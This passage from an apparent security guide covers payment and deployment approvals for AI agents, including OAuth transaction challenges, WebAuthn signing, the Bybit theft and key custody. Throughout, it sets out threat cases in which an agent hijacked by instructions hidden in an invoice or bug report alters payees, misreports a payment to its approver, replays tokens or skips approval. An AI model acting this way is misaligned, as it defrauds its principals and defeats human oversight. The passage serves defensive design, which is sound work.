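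The agent's own program could display "Pay Example Ltd £5,000?" and wait for the user to click yes. That may catch some mistakes, but the bank receives the same request whether or not the user clicked. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) makes this objection to current agent systems, where "human approval" often means a local question whose answer the service can't verify. The AIMS draft on agent identity (IETF, 2026) says an agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". The agent's software has to turn the click into a grant that the authorisation server issues and the bank can check.

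### The £5,000 payment in ten steps

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the service that carries out an action to require approval for it. Its own example is a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd. The design needs a program that the draft calls the client, in addition to the agent, the bank's payment service, the authorisation server and the approver. Here the client is an approval app on the finance manager's phone, where the agent can't control it.

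1. The agent asks the payment service to pay Example Ltd £5,000. It sends its usual access token and a header saying that it can pass on a challenge.
2. The payment service finds that the token allows payments in general, but that this one needs specific approval.
3. The service declines to pay for now. It returns an error with a transaction challenge, which is a description of the payment signed with the service's own key.
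4. The agent passes the challenge to the approval app without changing it.
5. The app checks the signature, the sender, the intended authorisation server and the expiry time, then sends the challenge to that server. It may show the finance manager the contents first, so that she can stop there.
6. The authorisation server makes its own checks, works out who has to approve the payment and asks her. Meanwhile, the app asks the server for the result every five seconds or so.
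7. She approves, and the server issues an access token for this payment to the app.
8. The app gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent sends the payment request again with the new token.
10. The payment service compares the token with the challenge and the request, and pays if they match.

The challenge has these main fields:

| Field | Meaning | In the draft's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iss | The service that wrote and signed the challenge | resource.example.com |
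| aud | The authorisation server that should handle it | as.example.com |
| iat and exp | When the service issued it and when it expires | Five minutes apart |
| jti | A unique number for this challenge | A random identifier |
| txn | A unique number for the transaction, which the token must repeat | A random identifier |
| authorization_details | The action itself, as structured data | Initiate a payment of GBP 5000.00 to Example Ltd |
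| reason | An explanation for people to read | Approval is required before initiating this payment |
| act (optional) | Who attempted the action | The agent's identifier |

In the example, the authorisation server waits up to five minutes for an answer, and the token expires two minutes after the server issues it. A company whose finance manager sits in hour-long meetings should extend the wait, because otherwise the agent has to start again and she gets a second prompt for the same payment. The token's limit is separate and can stay short, since the agent should be ready to use the token at once.

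### Describing the action precisely

An ordinary OAuth token lists scopes, short labels such as "payments" that can't easily express an amount or a payee. The challenge instead uses Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that describes a permission as structured data with named fields. The authorisation server may narrow but not broaden the details the bank asked it to approve.

The format doesn't guarantee that the fields are enough to identify one exact action. The draft's example identifies the payee only by name. Suppose the finance manager approves £5,000 for Example Ltd, and the agent then sends a request with the same name and amount but a different account number. If the bank compares only the fields in the token, it will accept the payment. Fraudsters attempt the same substitution with fake invoices, so the payment service should include the account number in the signed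 details.

Other actions need equally specific fields:

| Action | What the approval should fix | A vague version that leaves the agent a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a supplier | Paying account, payee's name and account number, amount, currency, invoice number | "Pay Example Ltd" |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Supplier record, old account number, new account number | "Update the supplier" |
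| Deploy code | Hash of the finished release, target system | "Deploy the latest version" |
| Grant administrator rights | Account, role, system, end date | "Give Sam access" |
| Delete a database | The database's unique identifier, and which backups go with it | "Remove the old database" |

Approving "the latest version" is risky even with an honest agent, because a colleague may add code between the approval and the deployment. If the approval includes a hash of the release, the deployment service can refuse any other release.

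The draft also lets the token contain a reference to a record at the payment service instead of the full details, which keeps private data out of the token. But if someone can edit the record afterwards, the auditor can't tell what the finance manager approved, so the reference should include a hash of the record.

### Altered payees, false summaries and replayed tokens

If text hidden in an invoice takes over the agent, the agent could change the payee in the challenge before it reaches the approval app. The payment service's signature would then fail verification, and the app and the authorisation server must both reject the challenge. The agent can't produce a new signature because it doesn't have the service's key.

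It could also wait until the finance manager has approved and then change the payee in the request at step 9. The token still authorises a payment to Example Ltd, so the payment service must refuse the altered request. A service that checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, without comparing it with the request, would pay the wrong account.

A more subtle attack leaves both signatures intact. The agent starts a £50,000 payment, relays the genuine challenge for it, and tells the finance manager in its chat window that a £5,000 payment is waiting. Rosomakho and colleagues require the app and the server to treat anything the agent writes as advisory and to display only information from the validated challenge or the bank's own records, so the approval screen should show £50,000. The manager still has to read that screen instead of relying on the chat.

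The challenge also does not correct a request that was wrong from the start. If the agent copied a fraudster's account number from the invoice into its first request, the bank signs an accurate description of a fraudulent payment. The finance manager then has to notice the unfamiliar account number.

The draft controls replay less tightly. It recommends but does not require that services treat tokens for high-impact or unrepeatable actions as single-use. If an agent could reuse the example token once a second for the two minutes the token is valid, it would pay out £600,000 on one approval. The payment service should record the transaction number as used in the same step that releases the money, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

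If the connection fails after the agent uses a single-use approval to send the payment, the agent can't determine whether the money has gone. When the agent repeats the same request, the service should return the original result without paying again or requiring another approval from the finance manager.

A thief might take the token before the agent uses it. The draft recommends tying tokens for high-impact actions to a key, but the example uses a bearer token. If the challenge names the agent, the token must be bound to the same agent, so an approval for the invoice agent doesn't authorise a payment by another agent.

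If an agent's request does not indicate support for challenges, the payment service must not send one unless it already knows that the client can handle it. If the service does not know, the bank should refuse the payment, because otherwise an agent could avoid the approval rule by leaving out a header. The same rule must cover every other way of moving the money, including older interfaces that the bank keeps for existing customers.

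All of this is still a proposal, in a draft that dates from June 2026 and expires on 27 December unless revised. The IETF lists slides on it for the OAuth group's session of 23 July, and DeCock, who follows these standards for the identity software company Duende, still called it an early draft in August. A company can already use the design at its own checkpoint in front of the bank, but it can't count on other companies' products to handle its challenges.

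### The older backchannel method

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, is an established way to get consent on a separate device. A program tells the authorisation server whose consent it needs, and the server sends a prompt to that person's phone. If she agrees, the program receives a token. The agent never handles her credentials, and she doesn't have to be at the computer where the agent runs.

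In March 2026, Yubico, IBM and the identity company Auth0 promoted a joint design that uses CIBA. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, describes it in a post written with Yubico. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones through. For a risky action, Auth0 sends the approver a request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and the approver confirms by tapping a YubiKey.

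The companies say that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the approval, and that it provides non-repudiation. The post reports no tests and doesn't explain whether the YubiKey signs the transfer details or only an ordinary login challenge. If it signs only a login challenge, the tap shows that someone with the approver's key was present, but only Auth0's records link the tap to $500,000 and Vendor X. The approver could then plausibly claim that the tap was for something else.

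CIBA also falls short when the need for approval arises mid-task. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that the client starts a CIBA request, but in this case the service receiving the action needs to start it. Suppose the bank notices that a supplier's account number changed yesterday and wants a person to confirm the next payment. The agent has no information about the bank's rule, so it hasn't requested approval. The bank can refuse the payment, but it can't use CIBA to return a signed description for someone to approve. The agent's side has to start a new request and write its own description of the payment.

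Lombardo co-wrote the AIMS draft, which recommends CIBA for turning a local click into a real grant but acknowledges that it fits poorly. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 3 June, records the same objection and some debate about whether applications should handle late approvals themselves. If they did, each bank could design a screen that suits its payments, but every agent would have to deal with a different approval process at every service.

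CIBA works better if the company's own checkpoint applies the rules. The checkpoint has the June mandate's rule that payments above £250 need approval, so it can hold the agent's request and start the CIBA process itself. It should copy the payee and amount from the held request and, after approval, release that same request. If it has the agent send a new request instead, it must compare the new request with the held one.

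### Putting the payment's hash in a WebAuthn challenge

Neither CIBA nor the transaction challenge requires a hardware key. Rosomakho and colleagues leave the method of approval to the authorisation server, which may approve an action under a policy without asking anyone. The draft also doesn't require the token to name the approver. The token therefore proves that the authorisation server allowed the payment, but to learn whether the finance manager agreed, the auditor has to rely on that server's records, which are weaker evidence than her own signature on the payment.

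She can produce one with an ordinary passkey or security key. The Agent Authenticator design uses the hash of a mandate as the WebAuthn challenge, and the authorisation server can do the same with a single payment. Write *T* for the bank's signed transaction challenge and *r* for a fresh 32-byte random value. The authorisation server computes

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *T*)

and sends *c* as the WebAuthn challenge, which the security key signs as usual. The random value keeps the challenge unpredictable even if an attacker knows everything about the payment.

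To check the approval, the server hashes the stored *r* and *T* again and confirms that the result matches the challenge in the client data. It then runs the usual WebAuthn checks, including the PIN or fingerprint check.

The company has to keep the exact bytes of *T*. A program that reads the payment into a database and later writes it out may turn "5000.00" into "5000", which means the same to a person but gives a different hash. The auditor's signature check would then fail even though the approval was genuine.

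Anyone with *r*, *T*, the client data, the authenticator data and the finance manager's public key can verify this signature. That could include the bank and an outside auditor as well as the authorisation server. But they need software that understands WebAuthn. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that standard FIDO2 signatures (the kind security keys make for WebAuthn) wrap the data in other information, so they work only with FIDO2 verifiers. A program that checks signed PDFs or software releases won't accept one.

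The signed data also looks like a login, so if the finance manager's security key has no screen, malware on her laptop could get her to approve a £50,000 payment when she expects to log in. The company can give her a separate credential for approvals, which makes the records clearer, but the malware could request that credential instead.

### Signing the data itself

The YubiKey 5.8 firmware includes a preview extension, previewSign, that signs exactly the bytes it receives. To set it up, the finance manager touches her YubiKey once, and it returns public data from which a server can derive any number of new public keys, with a ticket for each. When she approves a payment, her computer normally hashes the payment statement and sends the hash to the YubiKey with a ticket. After she touches it again, the YubiKey uses the ticket to recreate the matching private key, signs the hash and discards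 the private key.

The result is a standard signature under ECDSA, a widely used algorithm. Anyone with the statement, the signature and the derived public key can verify it with ordinary ECDSA software, without a YubiKey or any code from Yubico. A bank that already accepts ECDSA signatures on payment files could check the finance manager's approval without adding support for WebAuthn. People could use the same method to sign contracts and software releases.

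Yubico warns against using the extension in production. The extension and its algorithm will change before general release, so software built on them now may stop working.

A previewSign signature covers only the data supplied, so the auditor doesn't get the signed site identity or the flags for a touch and a PIN check that a WebAuthn signature provides. The company therefore needs other evidence that the device required a touch, and the statement itself must include any expiry time or transaction number.

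Derived keys create another problem for attribution. Yubico designed them so that a verifier can't tell whether two keys came from the same device, which helps protect privacy when someone shows an identity credential to several services. But an auditor wants to link those keys. The company therefore has to record which derived keys belong to the finance manager before she uses them, and protect that list as carefully as her enrolment record.

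### Amount and payee in payment law

EU payment law already requires this kind of binding, which it calls dynamic linking. Article 5 of the 2018 regulation on strong customer authentication applies it to remote electronic payments. The bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

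A fresh login alone doesn't satisfy these rules. Including a hash of the payment in the WebAuthn challenge can link the approval to that payment, if the finance manager sees the amount and payee and the bank checks the hash against the payment. The law doesn't require a hardware key or a particular signature format.

For batches, the rule requires the code to be specific only to the total amount and the specified payees, not to each payee's share. Suppose a batch pays £5,000 to Example Ltd and £50 to a courier. If the agent swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, but the courier gets £4,950 too much. A company that lets the finance manager approve forty payments at once should therefore hash the complete list, including the amount for each account number.

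Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification built on WebAuthn, can provide dynamic linking in a web browser. A shop or payment provider passes the payment details to the browser, which displays them in its own window, and the customer confirms with a passkey or similar credential. The browser adds the amount, the currency and the payee's name or website to the client data, and marks the operation as a payment. The customer's signature covers all of this, so the bank can tell the signature apart from one made for a login. A shop can start the process with a credential that the customer registered with her bank, but the bank still verifies the result.

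The specification suits online shopping better than supplier invoices. It has no standard field for the payee's account number, so the finance manager's company would still need to put the hash of the full instruction in the challenge. Chrome supports the specification, but a company should test any other browser its approvers use.

| Method | What the approver's key signs | Who can verify it | Main limitation |
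| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash in a WebAuthn challenge | A hash of the action, with the site's identity and the touch and PIN flags | Anyone with the public key, the stored data and WebAuthn software | The signed data looks like a login |
| previewSign on a YubiKey | Only the data supplied, usually a hash | Anyone with the statement, the derived public key and ordinary ECDSA software | Not for production |
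| Secure Payment Confirmation | Amount, currency and payee's name or website, with the site's identity and flags | As for WebAuthn, with an extra check of the payment fields | No standard field for the payee's account number |

### A checklist for one approval

A company can test an approval system with small payments between its own accounts, or with harmless changes on a test server. It should repeat the tests after every software update.

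- **Exact parameters.** The approval should fix every detail that affects the result. Approve a payment, then change the amount, the account number and the currency in separate attempts. The service should refuse each one.
- **Single use.** The service should carry out an approved action once. Send the same approved request twice in a row, then send two copies of another approved request at the same moment. Each approval should produce one payment.
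- **Expiry.** Both the request for approval and the resulting token need a time limit. Answer one request after its deadline, and use another token a minute too late. Neither should produce a payment.
- **Named approver.** The record should identify the finance manager and the key she used, and include her signature on the action. Try to approve with a valid key that belongs to someone without authority for that amount.
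- **A check by the service that executes the action.** The payment service, or a checkpoint that the agent can't bypass, should compare the approval with the final request. Send a request straight to the service with no approval, and repeat the attempt through every interface that can move money.

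## Showing approvers what they are signing

The payment service can refuse any request that differs from what the finance manager signed, but that protects her only if she signed what she meant to. If malware on her laptop displays a £5,000 payment while her security key signs a £50,000 one, every later check succeeds.

In February 2025, hackers used this kind of substitution to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. No AI agent took part, but people who approve an agent's actions depend on their screens just as Bybit's signers did.

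### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, which is meant for money that rarely moves. At least three people had to sign each transaction from it. They used hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens that hold a key and sign without releasing it. They prepared and collected the signatures through a website run by a supplier, Safe.

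The attackers first targeted Safe, Bybit's supplier. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe's preliminary findings. On 4 February, the attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop, probably by tricking the developer into downloading a malicious project. They then got past multi-factor authentication by hijacking the developer's active sessions with Amazon's cloud service. By 19 February, they had put altered code on Safe's website. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), investigators from the security firm Sygnia found that this code acted on only two wallet addresses, Bybit's and one that probably belonged to the attackers, so the site worked normally for everyone else.

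On 21 February, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to one used for daily business. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what probably happened next from the altered code:

1. A signer opened Safe's genuine website, which displayed the intended transfer.
2. When the signer clicked to sign, the altered code saved a copy of the transfer and sent different data to the hardware wallet.
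3. The signer confirmed on the device, which returned a valid signature on the substituted data.
4. The code put the original transfer back, attached the signature and sent both to Safe's server.
5. The next signer saw the original transfer waiting for approval, and the code made the same substitution.
6. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the substituted transaction themselves.

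| Field | The transfer on the web page | The data the signers signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Bybit's own wallet | A program the attackers had put on the blockchain three days earlier |
| Amount of ether | The sum Bybit wanted to move | Zero |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall", which runs another program's code with the wallet's own powers |
| Attached instruction | None | A function named "transfer", with an amount of zero |

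The substituted transaction changed the cold wallet's rules instead of moving money. The wallet was a small program on the blockchain that stored the address of a larger program containing its rules. The attackers' "transfer" function replaced that address with the address of their own program. From then on, the wallet ran their program, which let them empty it without any more signatures. Two minutes later, they restored the clean files on Safe's website.

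By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million and had another $30.5 million frozen, together about 5% of the loss (Bybit, 2026).

### What worked, what failed and who was responsible

The keys stayed in the hardware wallets. The signatures were mathematically valid, and the wallet's program correctly checked them before it acted. Three authorised people signed, as the quorum required. But all three relied on the same web page, so a single alteration to it deceived them all. Check Point Research concludes that wallets needing several signatures aren't secure if someone can deceive the signers.

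In the Bybit incident, both the display and the check on the signing device failed. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had confirmed that the web address was Safe's but hadn't checked the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Safe's server also accepted a signature that didn't match the transaction stored with it. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe has since added a check for this mismatch. The check would have rejected the first signature, but attackers who controlled the page could probably have found another way to hide the change.

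CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) compares the dispute that followed to one between the exchange WazirX and its supplier Liminal Custody after a $230 million theft. Bybit (2025) stressed that outside investigators had found no compromise of its own systems and that the attackers had deceived its signers through Safe's systems. DL News reported that Safe admitted the attack came through its developer's machine, but said Sygnia had found no flaws in its smart contracts or source code. Someone familiar with the matter told CoinDesk that the theft would have been impossible if Bybit hadn't "blind signed". Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, called Safe's statement vague and asked how the attackers had got past the Ledger check when there were several signers.

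Each company's criticism of the other is fair. Safe let one developer's hijacked session change the code that its customers' browsers ran. Bybit had bought devices with separate screens but relied on the web page instead. Checking those screens would have been hard, though. Rivas and colleagues show how the two requests would have looked in a common wallet program. Both were mostly long strings of letters and digits, and the most important difference was a 1 in place of a 0, which indicated a delegatecall. Bybit had signed a legitimate delegatecall in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it.

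### What you see is what you sign

*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) states the goal for Ethereum as "What You See Is What You Sign". The same goal applies equally to bank payments and software releases.

The approver signs data *D* and sees a display of it, *R*(*D*). The component that produces *R*(*D*) must use the same copy of *D* that the key signs, and attackers must not be able to alter that component. If two versions of *D* would have different effects, *R*(*D*) must differ too. A screen that shows only the payee's name breaks this rule, because payments to two accounts under the same name would look identical. The approver must also be able to understand what she sees. A hash of *D* differs for every version, but she can't tell from it what she is approving. Approving data whose meaning the signer can't read on the signing device is called blind signing.

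A security key without a screen can't meet this requirement alone. Adding a screen wouldn't be enough, because WebAuthn gives the key only a hash to sign. The key would also need the full payment statement and software to display it.

The first version of WebAuthn, in 2019, had an optional feature that let a website send a short text for the authenticator itself to display, and the signature would cover that text. Browsers didn't implement it, and W3C dropped it from Level 2 in 2021. Secure Payment Confirmation, which relies on the browser's own window, does not protect against malware that controls the browser.

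### What each remedy still trusts

| Remedy | What the approver still has to trust | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate device with its own screen | The device's maker, and the device's ability to decode the data | On sale for cryptocurrency and for some banks' customers |
| Protected display on a phone | The phone's chip and protected software | Available on few phones |
| Structured descriptions (ERC-7730) | Whoever wrote and reviewed the description | Public registry open, standard still a draft |
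| Simulation of the outcome | The simulator, and that it received the data the key will sign | Common for cryptocurrency |
| Comparing a hash through a second channel | The second computer, and the approver's patience | Tools available, display standard still a proposal |

Some banks, especially in Germany, already give customers a small reader with a screen. The customer scans a code from the bank's web page, and the reader displays the amount and the account number and generates a second code, which she types into the page. Malware on her laptop can't change what the reader displays. But the reader usually computes the second code with a secret that the bank also holds, so the code is weaker evidence for an auditor than a signature would be.

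Hardware wallets can sign transactions but can decode only simple ones without help. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) counts fewer than 200 special add-ons for Ledger devices, with major financial applications missing. The hardware maker Foundation has a beta signing app for its $349 Passport Prime, which signs without a USB or Bluetooth connection and displays a fingerprint of each transaction for the owner to check.

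A phone can serve as the separate device if the agent and the laptop have no control over it. The finance manager reads the payment in the approval app and taps her security key against the phone, so malware on the laptop can't affect either step. She still has to trust the phone's operating system. Android 9 introduced Protected Confirmation in 2018 to remove that dependence. A protected area of the phone takes over the screen, displays the text, waits for a physical button press and signs. The signature can also cover extra data that the phone doesn't display, so the bank must keep payment details out of that part. Support was optional and mostly limited to Google's Pixel phones, so a company can't rely on it. On an iPhone, the double-click that confirms an Apple Pay purchase goes straight to the secure chip, so software can't fake it, but the ordinary operating system draws the screen.

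*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), which Ledger initiated, lets an application's developers publish a file that tells wallets how to display its transactions. In its example of a token transfer, the file lists the contracts it applies to, labels the function "Send", and tells the wallet to display one number as an amount of the right currency and another as a recipient. An amount stored as 500000000000000000 then appears as 0.5 ETH. The wallet must check that the file applies to the contract before using it.

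The description isn't part of the transaction, so a false one can accompany a valid signature. Anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers can vouch for it, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust. The Ethereum Foundation opened its registry for these files in May 2026. The standard is marked as a draft, and by mid-2026 Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* still targeted version 1, which the standard now lists as deprecated. Developers in the *EIP-7730* discussion disagree about how to handle withdrawn descriptions. One argues that it is enough for a wallet not to show a description that has no valid endorsement. Another wants a separate status for descriptions removed as malicious, so that the wallet can tell a known danger from a missing file.

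At Bybit, the attackers' program was three days old and would almost certainly have had no approved description. The theft would still have succeeded if the wallets had then shown raw data and the signers had signed as usual. A missing description should therefore block the signature, at least for high-value wallets. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* suggests having developers put a hash of the description in the contract itself. That removes the need for a registry, but it wouldn't have helped at Bybit, because the attackers wrote the contract and had already named its function "transfer".

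A simulator runs the transaction on a copy of the current data and reports the result. In October 2024, attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital with a similar substitution, and CertiK says neither reviews of the web page nor simulations revealed the substitution. The simulator had probably received the data from the page, not the data sent to the hardware wallets. A simulation of the right data can also mislead if it reports only balances. For the Bybit transaction, it would have shown no money leaving the wallet, so the report also has to include changes in who controls the wallet.

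A signer can check a transaction by comparing two hashes. The hardware wallet displays the hash of what it is about to sign, and a second computer calculates the hash of the intended transaction. This would have exposed the Bybit substitution if the second computer had worked from the original transfer. A match proves only that both devices have the same data, so someone must also read that data on the second computer. Cyfrin, the security firm that wrote the ERC-8213 proposal for displaying such hashes, recommends comparing hashes for transactions that descriptions can't cover. A supporter in the *ERC-8213* discussion argues that readable text alone leaves people comparing long addresses by eye, which exposes them to lookalikes.

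The signer has to check that the whole hash matches. If they compare only the first four and last four characters, an attacker needs about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts to find a harmful transaction with the same eight, which an ordinary graphics card can do in minutes. Trail of Bits estimates that a rigorous check across several devices takes several minutes and says that few people, if any, do it routinely. Such a delay may be acceptable for a transfer of $1 billion, but not for twenty requests a day. If the wallet displayed the data as a QR code, a second device could read it and the signer wouldn't have to compare by eye.

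A company can also limit what a signature can do. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends disabling delegatecalls, or accepting them only for a specific program, and suggests limits on where money can go. Any of these could have stopped the theft even with all three signers deceived. Bybit had an AI system that screened withdrawals, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Such systems look for unusual patterns and can miss a transaction that resembles normal business, so a fixed rule against changes of control is easier to enforce.

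### A screen for approving a payment

For the £5,000 payment, the approval app on the finance manager's phone could show the following.

| Line on the screen | Example | Where the app gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | £5,000.00, sent once, today | The bank's signed transaction challenge |
| To | Example Ltd, account 12345678 | The same challenge |
| Name check | The account holder's name matches | The receiving bank |
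| Account history | **New account. The last 11 payments to this supplier went to 87654321** | The bank's payment records |
| Invoice | 2083, with a link to the original | The company's archive |
| Requested by | Invoice agent, 15:11 | The agent's access token |
| Can it be undone? | Only if the recipient or its bank cooperates | The bank's rules |

The account history is the most useful line. A fraudulent invoice can contain a real supplier's name and a plausible amount, and few people remember account numbers. The bank or the company can compare the account number with those used in earlier payments and flag a change. If the account is new, the finance manager should ring the supplier on a phone number already on file, because the one on the invoice may be the fraudster's.

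The approval screen should not show the agent's explanation of the payment. Other outside text can also mislead approvers, since a supplier could register a name long enough to push the account number out of view, or one that ends in "already approved". The app should display such text only in its own field, shorten long names, and keep every payment detail visible without scrolling. The approval button should read "Pay £5,000.00 to 12345678" instead of "OK", and "Refuse" should be just as easy to press.

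If a payment needs two approvers, each should view it through a different system, for example the bank's app for one and the company's own checkpoint for the other. An attacker would then have to alter both systems.

### A screen for approving a code deployment

A payment has a handful of fields, but a new software release may differ from the old one in thousands of lines. Most developers track code with Git, which gives each saved version a commit hash, usually 40 characters long. Git computes the hash from the files and their history, so it is exact enough to sign. But the head of engineering cannot tell from the hash whether a version corrects a spelling mistake or removes the password check.

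An approver can read a summary such as "Corrects the date format on invoices", but many different versions of the code would fit it. Suppose the agent fixing the date format follows an instruction hidden in a bug report and adds a line that sends each invoice to an outside server. The summary is still true, but it leaves out the change she would have refused.

The agent that proposes the release shouldn't write the summary. If it misunderstood the task, it will describe what it meant the code to do. If an attacker controls the agent, they control both the code and the summary, as the Bybit attackers controlled both the web page and the data sent for signing. A second model that reads only the code changes is better, but an attacker could add a comment to the code instructing the model to describe everything as a spelling correction.

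The approval screen should start with facts that an ordinary program calculates from the code, and a person who has read the changes should write the summary.

| Line on the screen | Example | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Replace version 4.12 with 4.13 on the live invoice system | The deployment service |
| Size of the change | 3 files, 41 lines, with a link to every change | A comparison with the version now live |
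| Sensitive changes | **Contacts a new outside address: collect.example** | Fixed rules that search the code |
| Tests | 1,204 passed, none failed | The test system, for this exact release |
| Summary | Corrects the date format on invoices | The developer who reviewed the code, who signed the same commit hash |
| Can it be undone? | Restore 4.12 in about two minutes, but not data already sent | The deployment service |

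The comparison has to start from the live version. If it covers only the latest commit, the agent can hide a harmful line in an earlier one. The fixed rules will miss some things, since code can build an external address from pieces that no search recognises. For a release that touches payments or access rights, the head of engineering should open the full list of changes or rely on a reviewer who has done so.

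The approval app can fetch the code, recalculate the commit hash and refuse to continue if it differs from the one in the request, so nobody needs to compare hashes by eye. But the commit hash identifies only the source code, and the company runs a program built from it. An attacker who controls the build system can add the harmful line after everyone has approved. The signed statement should therefore also include the hash of the finished program, and a separate build system should rebuild the program from the same commit and get the same hash.

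## Key custody: storing, splitting and using an organisation's keys

When the finance manager signs her approval of a £5,000 payment, a checkpoint in many companies verifies it and then signs the payment instruction with the company's own key. The bank acts on the company's signature rather than the manager's, so a thief who gets hold of that key can skip the approval process, however carefully the company designed it.

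Most organisations have several keys that make actions take effect. They differ in what a thief could do with them and how hard they are to replace.

| Key | Effect of a signature | What a thief could do | If the organisation loses the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approver's key | Shows that one person consented | Approve actions in her name, up to her limit | She registers a new one in person |
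| Payment key | The bank pays | Send payments that nobody approved | It agrees a new key with the bank, and payments stop meanwhile |
| Code-signing key | Computers accept a software release | Distribute malware as genuine software | It has to get every computer to trust a new key |
| Token-signing key | Services accept an access token | Issue tokens for any user, including approvals nobody gave | It publishes a new public key and issues new tokens |
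| Wallet key | Money moves on a blockchain | Take everything in the wallet | The money is usually lost for good |

The last column is useful for deciding which keys need a backup. A wallet key needs one because nobody can issue a replacement, but the finance manager's key doesn't because she has already registered a spare.

### The Microsoft key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May 2023, hackers began using login tokens they had signed themselves to read US officials' email. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The hackers had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, also accepted tokens signed with that key because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks.

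The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on that service. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The victims' own passwords and security keys offered no protection, because the hackers never had to log in.

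Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached* reports that the US State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft. The department had noticed suspicious activity in detailed logs of mailbox access. The forged tokens had valid signatures, so checking signatures alone would not have exposed them. A service can catch such a forgery by checking with the authorisation server that it issued the token, since the server has no record of a forged one.

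Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It first suggested that the key had leaked in a file saved after a software crash, but later said it had not found the key in any such file. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) reports that the company still had no answer when the review came out. Duo, a security company, notes that the operation may have started as early as 2021.

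The age of the key made the theft much worse. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, so a key from 2016 still worked seven years later. If Microsoft had retired the key and its services had stopped accepting it, the stolen copy would have been useless. If Exchange Online had checked that each key signed only the tokens it was meant for, the hackers could have reached consumer accounts but not government accounts.

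### What an HSM protects

An organisation can make this kind of theft much harder with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores keys and signs with them internally. It resembles the finance manager's security key, but it serves other computers and usually signs without a button press. FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US government's FIPS 140 standard, has four levels.

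| Level | Protection against physical attack | Who can use the module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary commercial construction | No login required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Anyone who logs in to an authorised role |
| 3 | Strong casing, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover | Identified individuals |
| 4 | Detection of an attempt to break in from any side, and defences against extreme temperatures and voltages | Identified individuals with more than one factor |

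Level 3 is a sensible minimum for a payment key, because tamper evidence at level 2 helps only if someone inspects the module before a thief uses the key. All four levels concern only the module and don't measure whether the organisation should have signed a particular payment.

Suppose the company's payment key is in a level 3 HSM and the invoice agent's server has permission to use it. An attacker who takes over that server can send the HSM a request to sign a £50,000 payment to the attacker's account. The HSM signs because the request came from a permitted server, so the attacker gets the money without extracting the key.

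The attacker can also work quickly. Sacra's *Agentic Wallets for Machine Payments* reports that Turnkey, a company that signs transactions for agents, advertises signing in under 100 milliseconds. At one every 100 milliseconds, a server could get 600 signatures in a minute.

### Checking policy at the signer

The component that controls the key therefore has to check the company's rules before each signature. For the £5,000 payment, it could work as follows:

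1. The agent's server sends the complete payment instruction and the finance manager's signed approval.
2. The signer reads the payee, account number and amount from the instruction, and refuses any format it doesn't recognise.
3. It verifies her signature, her authority for that amount and the match between her approval and the instruction.
4. It records the approval as used and updates the running totals.
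5. It signs the same copy of the instruction that it checked.

For a small payment under a mandate, the signer checks the mandate and its cumulative limits instead of a fresh approval.

Many HSMs accept a hash in place of the full data. The signer can't read an amount from a hash, so step 2 becomes impossible and the signer would be signing blind, as a person can. The company should switch off that option for its payment key, or make sure that only the component that checks the rules can use it.

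Some HSMs can run the customer's own small program, so the check and the key are inside the same protected machine. This is the strongest arrangement, but these programs are harder to write and update. A TEE can hold more complicated rules, although physical attacks such as TEE.fail may expose its keys. Many companies will use a separate signing server with sole access to the HSM. This works, but anyone who takes over that server can get anything signed, so the agent should only be able to submit requests to it.

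The people who can change the rules matter as much as those who can use the key. Changing the signer's rules or software should require several people and a delay, just as enrolling an approver does.

### A key's life from generation to destruction

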